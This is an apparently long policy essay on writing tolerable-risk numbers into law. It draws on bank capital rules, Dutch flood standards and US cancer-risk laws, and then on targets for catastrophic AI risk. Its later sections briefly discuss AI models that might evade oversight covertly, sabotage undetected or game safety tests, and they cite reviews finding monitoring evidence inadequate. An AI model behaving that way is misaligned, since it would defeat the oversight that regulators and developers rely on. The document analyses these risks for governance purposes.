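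In its remit, the government welcomed the review and stressed growth throughout, and the committee moved in the direction the Chancellor evidently wanted. But the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2025) shows that the committee met to agree its policy on 25 November, the day before the date of her letter. If a crisis comes, she can say that the committee chose the number, and the committee can say that it was balancing resilience against growth as she had asked. The committee also decides where the loosening should stop. In November 2026 it kept the 13 percent benchmark and warned that going much further would risk instability, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026).

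The amount of protection a fixed capital benchmark provides can change over time. Average risk weights at the major banks have fallen by 7.5 percentage points since the start of 2016, so the old 14 percent benchmark now corresponds to about £60 billion less capital than it would have with the earlier weights. This is sensible if the assets became safer, but if banks or their regulators merely learned to classify the same assets as safer, the public lost protection without anyone announcing a lower standard.

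The system contains one explicit probability. Regulators set most of the extra requirements for an individual bank's risks so that the bank has a 99.9 percent chance of surviving a year's losses, which implies a tolerated failure rate of one in 1,000 a year. The figure matches the approach in most of the Basel Committee's international minimum standards for banks. It is the nearest thing British banking has to a risk threshold, but it does not appear in the Chancellor's remit. It also applies to one bank at a time, whereas the most damaging crises involve many banks failing together.

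Paul Tucker has argued that elected politicians should set a standard of resilience for the financial system, meaning how severe a shock it must withstand while continuing to provide its services. The central bank would then work out the capital and other safeguards needed. A legislature might require, for example, that banks be able to keep lending through a shock as bad as that of 2008. At present the Bank of England tests the major banks against a "severe but plausible" scenario that it designs itself, so it sets much of the country's risk tolerance.

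Balls and his co-authors proposed that a body chaired by the Chancellor should watch for risks to the whole financial system and set a broad mandate, while a separate committee at the Bank remained free to choose the instruments. They were particularly worried about accountability for limits on mortgages that are large relative to the borrower's income, which affect first-time buyers most. The Financial Policy Committee limits such loans to 15 percent of new mortgages. In 2025 it recommended letting individual lenders exceed that share as long as the total across all lenders stayed in line with it, and the Chancellor praised the change for helping people to buy homes.

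Her praise suggests the main danger in giving a minister more control. Cheap mortgages are popular now, and the crisis they might contribute to could come under another government, so a Chancellor who chairs the body faces much the same temptation as one who sets interest rates before an election. Tucker's standard would be less exposed to that temptation if Parliament fixed it in advance and had to vote openly to weaken it, but it would still leave a good deal to the experts. In 2015 the committee chose a lower capital figure than many outside estimates, largely because it trusted new arrangements for winding up failed banks. It would have had to make the same judgement under a politically set standard, and if its trust was misplaced, the banks would have fallen short of that standard without anyone knowing until the next crisis.

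## Laws that state a tolerable risk as a number

British bank regulators have no tolerated chance of a crisis to work from, but legislatures have fixed a tolerance for some other hazards and left engineers or agencies to meet it. The Netherlands has a figure for floods. The United States has had two for cancer: zero for food additives and one in a million for air pollution. (In nuclear power the regulator usually picks the number, as Behrens and Özcan observe in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*.)

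### Dutch dikes

About a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level, and more than half of it could flood. Since 2017 Dutch policy has been that nobody behind the dikes should face a yearly chance greater than 1 in 100,000 of dying in a flood. In a letter to parliament, the infrastructure minister explained how the dike standards follow from this limit (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat*, 2026). The main flood defences consist of 237 segments, nearly all of which have a maximum permitted yearly chance of flooding. This maximum is lower where a flood would kill more people, and may be lower still where it would do great economic damage or knock out vital infrastructure.

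Leaving those extra reasons aside, the calculation is roughly

P = (1/100,000) ÷ ((1 − e) × d)

Here P is the highest yearly chance of flooding allowed for the dike, e is the share of people who leave in time, and d is the chance that someone who stays will die. If d is 1 percent and nobody leaves, P is 1 in 1,000. If 55 percent leave, P rises to about 1 in 450, so a weaker dike meets the same limit.

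Politicians chose the 1 in 100,000 figure. Parliament also put the dike standards into the Water Act, but in 2024 they moved to a government decree, which ministers can amend without a new act. Experts do most of the remaining work. Regional water boards and the national water agency calculate whether their own dikes comply, under rules in the ministry's *Regeling veiligheid primaire waterkeringen 2023* (2023), and a government inspectorate checks that they followed them. The water boards and the agency can use the official models or choose others, according to ENW's *Bouwwerk hoogwaterbescherming*, a guide from the Dutch network of flood safety experts.

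The first assessment round ended in 2023. The inspectorate's report, ILT's *Landelijk beeld van de staat van de primaire waterkeringen* (2023), found that 62 percent of segments failed their standard and put 26 percent in the worst of five grades. The models could not yet give precise probabilities, so the assessors only graded how far each segment was from its standard. A segment also takes the grade of its weakest part, which may be a single lock. The minister told the lower house that the results were in line with expectations (Tweede Kamer, 2023).

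Some of the computed flood chances behind the grades could not have been right. In the national results, they ran as high as 1, which would mean a flood every year, yet no main dike had breached for decades. ENW's *Analyse grote overstromingskansen LBO-1* (2024) examined ten segments with a computed chance above 1 in 10 a year. The models were conservative, and assessors stopped refining their calculations once more work could not change the grade. A dike with a standard of 1 in 3,000 gets the worst grade for any chance above 1 in 100, so its grade would be the same at 1 in 50 as at 1 in 2.

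In 2024 the national flood protection programme (HWBP) cut its estimate of the length of dike that will need strengthening by 2050 from 2,000 kilometres to about 1,360, according to its *Opgave- en ontwikkelbehoeftegesprekken*. The legal standards had not changed. In the first round, assessors had mostly asked whether they could prove a dike safe, so they counted dikes they were unsure about as needing strengthening. The programme's experts instead asked how likely a flood was on the best available evidence, and they think the 2017 standards called for this approach from the start. This approach is clearly better for dikes whose computed flood probabilities are implausible. But some 700 kilometres still need further study. The experts expect to find that more than half of that length meets the standards, and if they are too optimistic, the people behind those dikes bear the extra risk.

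Parliament paid closer attention when the minister proposed to relax the standards for particular dikes, several of them on the Wadden Islands off the north coast.

| Dike | Highest yearly chance of flooding, current standard | Proposed standard | Effect on building work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiermonnikoog, both segments | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | Most of the planned strengthening falls away |
| Terschelling, one of two segments | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 100 | Possibly less work |
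| Texel, one of two segments | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Possibly less work |
| River Waal, two segments | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,000 | None for now, but recent strengthening will last longer |

The 2017 standards were based on the assumption that no islander would leave before a flood. Experts now think that 50 to 60 percent would reach safety in time. By the formula above, that change multiplies the permitted chance of flooding by 2 to 2.5. The tenfold change on Schiermonnikoog must therefore come mostly from new simulations in which floods kill fewer people, and perhaps from rounding, since each step in the standards is a factor of about three.

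In the parliamentary questions *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, Bromet, De Hoop and colleagues (2026) asked whether the dikes were now calculated to last longer only because earlier failure had become acceptable. The minister replied that the protection level had not changed, since the 1 in 100,000 limit still applied, and that independent experts had done a "non-political" calculation. If the new assumptions are right, he is correct about the limit. But the new standard relies on about half of the islanders leaving before a storm, whereas the old one protected them even if nobody left. Whether to rely on evacuation is partly a political choice.

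The House passed a motion asking the minister to wait until he had talked to the region and each island's safety strategy was clear. In June, he left the calculation to the experts but agreed to weigh the islands' safety plans and their cost at the end of 2026, before changing the decree (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, *Stand van zaken normering primaire keringen*, 2026). Members of parliament could object because the decree lists a number for every dike, and islanders saw theirs get worse. The new treatment of uncertainty affected hundreds of kilometres of dike but changed no published standard.

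The deadline also affects how much risk people live with. According to the Deltaprogramma, the national programme for flood protection and fresh water, 80 percent of people had the promised protection in 2020 and 83 percent will have it in 2030. Everyone else lives with a higher risk until builders upgrade their dike, which may be as late as 2050.

### The Delaney clause

In 1958 the US Congress set the tolerable cancer risk from food additives at zero. The Delaney clause, named after Congressman James Delaney, barred any food additive "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". Delaney was reacting to a decision by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to allow small amounts of Aramite, a carcinogenic pesticide, in food. Scientists had told Congress that nobody could determine a safe dose of a carcinogen. Under the clause, the agencies decided only whether an appropriate test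 had shown that a substance caused cancer. If it had, they could not weigh the size of the risk or the benefits of the additive.

Chemists in the 1950s typically measured residues in parts per million, so in practice "zero" meant any amount too small for them to detect. By the 1980s they could detect parts per billion or less, and laboratories had tested many more chemicals on animals. The clause therefore applied to traces that nobody would have noticed in 1958, although Congress had not changed its wording.

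Congress itself created an exception in 1962, when it let farmers give carcinogenic drugs to livestock as long as an approved test found no residue in the meat. The FDA had to decide how sensitive the test should be. In 1973 it proposed a test that could detect the dose it associated with a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100 million, and in 1977 it settled on 1 in 1 million. The agency had raised the tolerated risk a hundredfold by choosing a less sensitive test, while the law still required that the test find no residue.

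The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) went further with pesticides. On raw crops, the law let the agency weigh a pesticide's risks against its benefits. But if processing concentrated the residue above the level allowed on the raw crop, as when grapes become raisins, the residue counted as a food additive and the Delaney clause applied. A 1987 National Academy of Sciences report pointed out that the clause could ban a fairly safe pesticide while a more dangerous one stayed on sale because it did not concentrate. The Academy recommended a single negligible-risk standard of one in a million for all food. In October 1988 the EPA announced that it would tolerate carcinogens in processed food if the risk was negligible, and it kept four such pesticides on the market. *Opening the Door for Carcinogens*, a February 1989 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, objected that this gave a highly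 politicised agency broad discretion.

Opponents sued, and a federal appeals court ruled against the EPA in July 1992. Schroeder (1992) wrote for the court in *Les v. Reilly* that the clause was clear, that agencies had read it as an absolute ban for 30 years, and that Congress had re-enacted it without objecting to that reading. She acknowledged the argument that the EPA's system was more sensible, but held that revising the law was not the job of the court or the agency: "If there is to be a change, it is for Congress to direct." In Debelle and Fischer's terms, the EPA had treated the size of the tolerated risk as an instrument, but the court ruled that it was a goal for Congress to set.

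The ruling could have forced a ban on as many as 67 pesticides, according to a report at the time in BioWorld, a trade publication. It also affected fresh produce. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, another EPA policy meant that a pesticide that could not lawfully be present in processed food also lost its approval for the raw crop.

Congress rewrote the rule in 1996, without a dissenting vote. *The Consequences of Consensus* (Cross, 1997) describes a compromise in which farming interests got pesticide residues out of the Delaney clause, while groups that had defended the clause accepted a substitute they thought protective enough. The Food Quality Protection Act requires "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from all exposure to a pesticide, including through drinking water and household use. It does not say what probability counts as reasonable certainty, so the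 EPA now sets the number that Congress used to set. For some pesticides with important benefits, the Act allows up to ten times the usual risk in a year and up to twice the usual risk over a lifetime, but the EPA decides what the usual risk is.

Congress had known about the EPA's change of policy. Bills to allow negligible risks were pending in both houses when the court ruled, but Congress passed nothing until the ruling threatened to take pesticides off the market. The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 because it had caused tumours in male rats, although the agency said the dye does not cause cancer that way in humans.

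### One in a million in the Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the EPA to limit hazardous air pollutants with an "ample margin of safety" but gave no number. Congress added one in 1990. Factories first had to meet standards based on the best pollution controls already in use. The EPA then had about eight years to examine the remaining risk. It had to issue further standards for an industry if the most exposed person near any of its plants still faced an added lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more.

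The further standards must provide an ample margin of safety, but the law does not require them to bring the risk below one in a million. In a 1989 rule on benzene, the EPA had said that under this standard it would normally accept a risk to the most exposed person of up to about 1 in 10,000, and then ask whether more protection was worth the cost. Congress preserved this interpretation by citing it in the 1990 act. In 2008 a federal appeals court upheld the EPA's decision not to tighten its standards for a group of chemical plants, although the highest remaining risk was about 1 in 10,000. The risk that obliges the agency to act is thus about a hundredth of the risk it may finally accept. Congress did make one in a million a firm limit elsewhere in the same part of the act, by allowing the EPA to exempt an industry from the rules on carcinogens only if no plant in it exceeds that figure.

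Congress chose the trigger, and the EPA chose the higher figure with Congress's approval. The EPA also chooses the models it uses to estimate how emissions spread. It normally assumes that the most exposed person breathes the outdoor air at home for 70 years, and multiplies the dose by an estimate of the chemical's potency. In 2016 it concluded that ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment, was about 30 times more potent in adults than it had thought. Estimated risks near some plants rose above 1 in 10,000, though the plants were emitting no more than before. Congress did not vote on the new potency figure. It had provided for some oversight in 1990 by ordering the National Academy of Sciences to review the EPA's methods and the EPA to report on the remaining risks. In its 1999 report, the EPA asked for no change in the law, and Congress made none.

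### What AI lacks, and what carries over

The Dutch could reject a computed yearly flood probability of 1 because they had decades of experience with the same dikes. They can also pool evidence across the country's 237 dike segments. If each segment had a yearly failure chance of 1 in 1,000, the country would expect a breach about every four years, so a long period without one would be evidence that the average chance is lower. ENW warns that smaller computed chances are much harder to check against experience, and that some of them may be too low. Catastrophic AI risk has no comparable record, so a regulator could not catch even a gross error this way.

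Soil and water also behave the same way from decade to decade, and a chemical's potency stays fixed even when scientists revise their estimate of it. But developers replace AI models within months, and the people who misuse them look for weak points and change their methods. Behrens and Özcan add that models can show abilities their designers did not anticipate.

Estimates of cancer risk also rely on repeated exposure, but in animals. Roughly four in ten Americans develop cancer at some point, so nobody can observe one extra case in a million. Toxicologists instead give animals high doses, count the tumours and extrapolate down to the doses people receive, using a method the agency has fixed in advance. The resulting number is partly a convention, yet companies can plan around it and courts can enforce it. A legislature could prescribe a convention for AI too, but nobody can repeat a catastrophe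 hundreds of times to collect the data needed for extrapolation.

The Clean Air Act's trigger may work better for AI than a firm limit would. An estimate too rough to prove a model safe could still be good enough to require a regulator to examine the model and publicly explain its decision. A ban on any model "found" to have a dangerous ability would have the same problem as the Delaney clause, becoming stricter every time testers got better at finding such abilities.

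The explanatory notes to the Dutch Water Act provide for a review of the numbers every twelve years and name the evacuation estimates among the assumptions to check. A legislature could likewise require an AI regulator to list the few assumptions that most affect its estimates, such as how many people would try to misuse a model, and to report whenever a change in one of them loosens a requirement. Reviews for AI would have to be much more frequent.

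## Whether catastrophic AI risk can serve as a target

A legislature could write a number for catastrophic AI risk into law, as the Dutch did for flood risk. It could hold a regulator to that number only if the number worked as an operating target. A good operating target has to meet four criteria, and inflation meets all of them reasonably well.

| Test | What it requires | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
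| Defined | Everyone can tell what counts as a hit or a miss | 2 percent on a named price index |
| Measurable | Someone can find the current value with a small, known error | A statistics office collects prices every month |
| Responsive | The body's own actions move the quantity | Interest rates move inflation, after a delay |
| Checkable in time | Results arrive while the people responsible are still in office | Two or three years are usually enough |

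### A severity line without a probability

California's SB 53 and several other American bills define catastrophic harm by a severity threshold, which in SB 53 is 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Such a threshold does not set how often the public should have to tolerate that harm. Two legislators could both vote for the 50-death threshold even if one would accept a yearly chance of one in 100 and the other would refuse anything above one in a million. A regulator applying that threshold would have to be far stricter to satisfy the second legislator than the first.

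Even the definition of harm needs some work. Ten separate cyberattacks that cost $200 million each would do twice the damage of a $1 billion catastrophe, but none would meet the threshold. The drafters would also have to decide when an AI system has "enabled" an attack by people who also used textbooks and search engines. If the thresholds for deaths and damage are meant to be equally bad, they imply a value of about $20 million per life. A legislature could settle these points with careful drafting. Setting the missing probability is harder, because somebody has to choose a number and defend it.

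### Who would choose the probability

In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked specialists who should set thresholds for AI (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). They invited 268 members of an OECD expert network and 111 other AI researchers. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part and 116 finished. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

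| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments set outer bounds, companies set individual thresholds | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The statement with outer bounds comes closest to separating goals from means, and on average the experts were indifferent to it. This is only weak evidence against the central bank model, because that statement gave the technical choices to the companies and no statement offered an independent expert body. In the panels the experts preferred, the same people would choose both the tolerated risk and the tests.

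The respondents wanted input from academic and research institutions (1.43) more than from the public (0.66). Some warned that members of the public often lack the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a fair objection to giving the public a say in which tests to run, but a much weaker one to giving them a say in how much risk to tolerate, because knowing how a model works does not qualify anyone to decide how much danger other people should bear.

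The experts mildly favoured justifying a risk threshold with expert opinion (0.63), limits from other dangerous industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59), although they tended to agree that other industries' limits might not suit AI (0.82). They were neutral about using the risks that people accept in everyday activities such as driving (−0.02). They rejected a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67) and wanted different thresholds for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22). Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that the questions may have implied that thresholds are.

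In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer the public's risk tolerance from its behaviour by comparing the death rates of various activities with their benefits. He estimated that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those they cannot avoid, such as electricity generation. The stricter standard would apply to an AI catastrophe, since bystanders cannot opt out of it. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues asked people directly how safe various technologies should be, and found that they considered many existing risks too high. A limit based on the risks people put up with may therefore be looser than the one they would choose.

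Direct questions also have problems, because few people have a feel for the difference between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, so their answers may depend heavily on the wording. Opinion polls on AI mostly ask whether people are worried or want development to slow down, and neither answer can be converted into a probability. A better survey would offer trade-offs, such as whether people would wait five more years for a group of new medicines if the delay cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. With enough answers, a researcher could estimate how the public weighs safety against benefits, which is the AI counterpart of μ, the weight on lost output in Debelle and Fischer's model. A legislature could start from this estimate, but it would still have to decide how much to protect people who want far less risk than the average person.

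### Measuring the risk and influencing it

Once a legislature had set a limit, such as the earlier example of one in 10,000 a year, the regulator would have to determine whether a model exceeded it. The surveyed experts agreed that a lack of reliable methods for estimating risk makes thresholds hard to apply (1.23), and agreed more strongly that companies might play down risks to stay under them (1.44). They were neutral (0.00) on a strict rule that would forbid the release of any system above the threshold, mainly because the estimates are so unreliable.

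The risk that people lose control of an AI system may be the hardest to measure. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, writes that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of whether their models behave as intended, but a model may score well only because it learned in training to do well on such tests. Cotra adds that it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even for the next few months, because AI systems that improve AI research could suddenly lead to much more capable ones.

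The regulator also controls only part of the risk, because much of it depends on foreign developers, models that anyone can already download, and how many people want to do harm. A central bank faces outside shocks too, but it can offset a jump in energy prices by raising interest rates. An AI regulator can hardly offset a reckless release abroad by requiring more care from domestic developers.

Judging the regulator by each model's marginal risk would be fairer, because the regulator can restrict or block that model. But nobody observes the world without the model, so its marginal risk is hard to measure. If attacks killing more than 50 people already happened once a year on average, detecting an additional annual risk of one in 10,000 only by counting attacks would take nearly 400 million years of records.

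### Thirty thousand years without a catastrophe

Investigators could improve on counting attacks by tracing each one to the systems that contributed to it. Even if they never made a mistake, the regulator would have to wait a very long time to find out whether the target had been met.

Let p be the yearly chance that one system causes a catastrophe, and suppose that p is constant and that the years are independent. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in n system-years (one system in use for one year is one system-year) is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

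(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, the regulator needs about 30,000 system-years without a catastrophe. With 50 advanced systems in use at any time, that would take 600 years. If one catastrophe had occurred, the regulator would need about 47,000 system-years.

Copies of a model share the same weaknesses, so their failures are not independent. Someone who finds a way around one copy's safeguards can probably use it on the others. A company that runs a million copies at once would accumulate 30,000 system-years in eleven days, but it could not treat them as independent evidence of safety. The assumption of a constant p is also unrealistic. Even 30,000 clean years would be weak evidence about a new model with abilities that none of the earlier ones had.

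A parliamentary committee might not need 95 percent confidence and might be content to know that the regulator was probably doing its job, but even then a clean record would be weak evidence. Suppose two regulators each oversee 50 systems for ten years. One keeps the risk of catastrophe at the limit of one in 10,000 per system a year, while the other lets it rise to one in 1,000. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 95 percent under the careful regulator and 61 percent under the careless one. If the committee initially thought it equally likely to have appointed either, ten clean years would raise the odds that it had the careful one to only about three to two. Few legislatures would renew or dismiss anyone on that evidence. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, since at least one in the decade is about eight times as likely under the careless regulator, but that evidence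 would come only after people had died.

### METR's check on a risk described as "low"

Without a usable accident record, developers argue from what they know about their models and usually state the resulting risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, assesses misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It rates the expected harm from known misalignment as "low". It describes severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment as "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

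Words such as "low" cover a wide range of probabilities. If a risk is the product of three factors and each is rated "low", the risk is one in 1,000 when "low" means one in ten, and one in a million when it means one in 100. The first figure is ten times the illustrative limit of one in 10,000, and the second is a hundredth of it.

Anthropic's argument also relies heavily on its claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade oversight undetected. Staff have seen no serious sabotage, which is good evidence that there has been little if the claim is right, but much weaker evidence if it is wrong. Anthropic lists the possibility that it is wrong among the limitations of its analysis.

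*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written by three METR researchers, examined the argument in October 2026. The researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. The researchers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have concluded.

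An outsider could agree that the risk is "low" but could not confirm it the way anyone can confirm an inflation figure. The reason the risk is low also matters, because a regulator is accountable for the safeguards it requires. If the risk is low because models are still too weak to do much harm, a careless regulator will look as good as a careful one until developers build stronger models.

METR (2026) had reached a similar result in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. It agreed with the claim but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed largely because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

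METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR saw extensive private data for its November work on the same subject, but this better access helped only to a limited extent. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had been most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were quite unsure what to make of it. A government regulator could overrule a company's wish for secrecy, but it would face the same ambiguous evidence.

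Cotra thinks talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature because the claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute. She would rather outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and tell which evaluators are too friendly to the companies. She also expects outside scientists to push for standards that trade off safety and speed differently, because they would share in the harm but gain much less from speed. If she is right, the choice of who interprets the evidence would also affect how much risk society accepts.

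### Estimating without waiting for accidents

Nuclear engineers do not wait for meltdowns to estimate how often they will happen. They break an accident into steps, estimate the chance of each step and combine the results. An analyst can do the same for an attack that uses AI:

added risk = number of groups × chance that a group tries in a year × increase in its chance of success

Suppose 20 groups want to carry out an attack, each has a 5 percent chance of trying in a given year, and the model raises an attempt's chance of success from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. The added risk is then one in 10,000 a year, exactly at the limit. But if each of the three inputs could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from about one in 370 to one in 270,000. The regulator could honestly report either that the added risk was within the limit or that it was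 not.

Experiments can reduce the uncertainty in some of the inputs. Researchers can give one group of volunteers access to a model, withhold it from another, and compare how well the two do on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. They have no similar way to learn how many groups will attempt an attack, and a first success might inspire more attempts. The sum also leaves out any route to disaster that the analyst has not thought of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have adapted methods from nuclear power and aviation, but that the use of these methods on the most capable AI has been fairly limited so far. It also notes that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

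These models are more useful for choosing between precautions than for judging compliance. A safeguard that halves each group's chance of success halves this part of the risk whether there are 20 hostile groups or 60, so an error in the number of groups does not change the comparison between precautions.

### Forecasts as an intermediate target

Central banks face a mild version of the same delay. In economist Lars Svensson's 1997 model, a change in interest rates affects output after one year and inflation after two. Inflation today therefore reflects decisions from two years ago and any economic shocks since, so it is a poor guide to whether the bank is setting the right rate now.

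Svensson's solution was for the bank to target its own inflation forecast. If the bank forecasts inflation of 3 percent in two years and the target is 2 percent, it raises interest rates until the forecast is 2 percent. The forecast is an *intermediate target*, a quantity the bank controls in order to reach its final aim. The bank can control its forecast more closely than inflation itself, and outsiders can examine its reasoning immediately.

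A bank that also cares about output brings inflation back more slowly. In Svensson's model its forecasts follow the rule

π₂ − 2 = c(π₁ − 2)

where π₁ and π₂ are the inflation forecasts for one and two years ahead, in percent, and c is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the weight on output. If c is 0.5, for instance, a forecast of 4 percent for next year goes with a forecast of 3 percent for the year after. Published forecasts thus give outsiders a way to see how the bank is weighing inflation against output, which the British remit leaves largely to the Monetary Policy Committee.

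An AI regulator could work the same way. Before a company released a model, the regulator would publish a forecast of the added risk and require more safeguards until the forecast fell to one in 10,000. Members of parliament could question the forecast's assumptions without waiting for an accident record.

But inflation forecasts can soon be checked against actual inflation. If a central bank kept forecasting 2 percent and inflation kept coming in at 4 percent, the error would be obvious within a few years. An AI regulator whose forecasts were ten times too low would, on the earlier figures, still have a 61 percent chance of a decade without a catastrophe. It would also be tempted to meet its target by lowering the forecast instead of strengthening safeguards. A separate panel of forecasters could reduce this temptation, but experts' estimates of the danger from AI differ enormously, so whoever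 appointed the panel would have a lot of influence over the forecast.

Parliament could score the forecasters on more frequent events, such as the number of serious AI-assisted cyberattacks in the coming year or whether the next model will pass a given test. Forecasters who did well would deserve more trust than those who did badly. Their record would be less helpful for judging their forecasts of a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, because it may come about quite differently from ordinary incidents.

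### What insurers can estimate

Insurers regularly estimate losses from disasters that have not occurred. Since the attacks of September 2001, the US government has shared the largest terrorism losses with private insurers, and once a year the Treasury has insurers estimate what an imagined attack would cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. For another imagined attack, on nuclear power plants, estimated losses exceeded $240 billion. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and the whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose the same exercise for AI.

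Such an exercise could show which AI scenarios would pass the $1 billion line and by how much. It would also make officials think about countermeasures, which Carpenter and colleagues consider valuable even if the loss estimates are rough. They concede that AI catastrophes might be much larger than most terrorist attacks, and that one might set off others. They also expect underwriting discipline to reduce the weight given to the least plausible disasters. The loss estimates themselves are unlikely to do this, because the Treasury tells insurers to assume the attack has happened. The insurers therefore estimate the severity of the harm but not its probability, which the $1 billion line also leaves out.

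The price of an actual insurance policy would imply a probability. If an insurer thought the chance of a $1 billion loss was one in 10,000 a year, it would need to charge about $100,000 a year before expenses and profit, so a much higher premium would suggest that it saw a greater risk. But premiums include extra charges for uncertainty, and they leave out damage beyond what the insurer could pay. Insurers also lack the data to set them. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that figures on the frequency and size of AI losses are missing. It recommends a federal database of AI incidents modelled on the one for aviation safety. Such a database would soon improve estimates for common failures, but it would take far longer to help with catastrophes.

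### Comparative and qualitative targets

A regulator could avoid absolute probabilities by comparing models. It might require that a new model help an attacker no more than a named older one does, and that attempts to get past its safeguards succeed no more often. Testers could run the same trials on both models and report within weeks. Such a target is defined, measurable and checkable in time, and the regulator's decisions about the new model affect whether it is met.

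The rule's weakness is that it accepts whatever risk the older model posed. If that model was already too dangerous, the rule lets every later model be just as dangerous. The comparison must use the same older model every year, or small increases in risk will add up. It also covers only what the testers thought to test. The METR researchers believed the July models were safe mainly because of what the models could not do, and a new model could lose that protection by gaining an ability that no test covered.

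Safety regulators in other industries often use a qualitative rule that requires companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". An activity is unacceptable if its risk is above an upper limit, and needs no further precautions if its risk is below a lower one. Between the limits, companies must keep adding precautions unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed liked this scheme when applied to AI (0.90), and it partly avoids the problem of measuring risk. An inspector doesn't need to know whether the remaining risk is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000 to see that a company has left out a cheap precaution that its competitors use.

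Expensive precautions, such as delaying a profitable model by six months, would be harder cases. The regulator would have to decide how much money or delay a given reduction in risk is worth, which is a choice about risk tolerance. A legislature could keep some control by setting the ratio of cost to benefit in law, for example by requiring every precaution that costs less than ten times its expected benefit. But to apply that rule to a precaution against catastrophe, the regulator would again need to estimate how likely the catastrophe is.

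## From a tolerated risk to thresholds, evaluations and safeguards

Risk estimates that are too rough for judging a regulator's performance may still help the regulator write sensible rules. Koessler and colleagues based their 2024 proposal on this hope. They want a limit on risk to inform capability thresholds, and companies to rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding what to release, because testers can measure what a model can do more reliably than anyone can estimate the harm it will cause.

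### From a number to a decision

The procedure starts with the tolerated risk. Analysts then write harm scenarios, which trace the steps by which a model could contribute to a catastrophe. In a biological attack, for example, a group has to plan the attack, acquire a pathogen, grow enough of it, prepare it for use and release it. The analysts estimate how much a model would help at each step, and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the total risk would exceed the limit without safeguards. They use the same scenarios to identify safeguards that would bring the risk back under the limit. Testers run evaluations to find out whether a model has reached the threshold, and somebody then decides whether to release the model based on the results and the safeguards. Koessler and colleagues would use the amount of computation that went into training as a first filter, so that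 small models don't have to go through this process.

Most industries use risk limits more directly. They estimate each project's risk and add precautions until the estimate is within the limit. American nuclear regulators are an exception. They use their safety goals to decide which new requirements to impose on power plants in general, which makes them the closest precedent for the proposal.

A common risk limit lets a regulator be equally strict about cyberattacks and biological weapons, while thresholds chosen separately may allow far more risk in one field than in the other. A common limit also requires analysts to consider how likely a disaster is. In 2024 companies seemed mostly to ask whether a model's ability could lead to a disaster, which can make thresholds too strict, for instance when hostile groups have no access to the model.

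The limit has to depend on how many scenarios it covers. American regulators of rocket launches used to apply a limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast). They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total risk allowed about the same. An AI regulator that applied a limit of one in 10,000 separately to biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control would accept about three times as much risk as one that applied it to all three combined.

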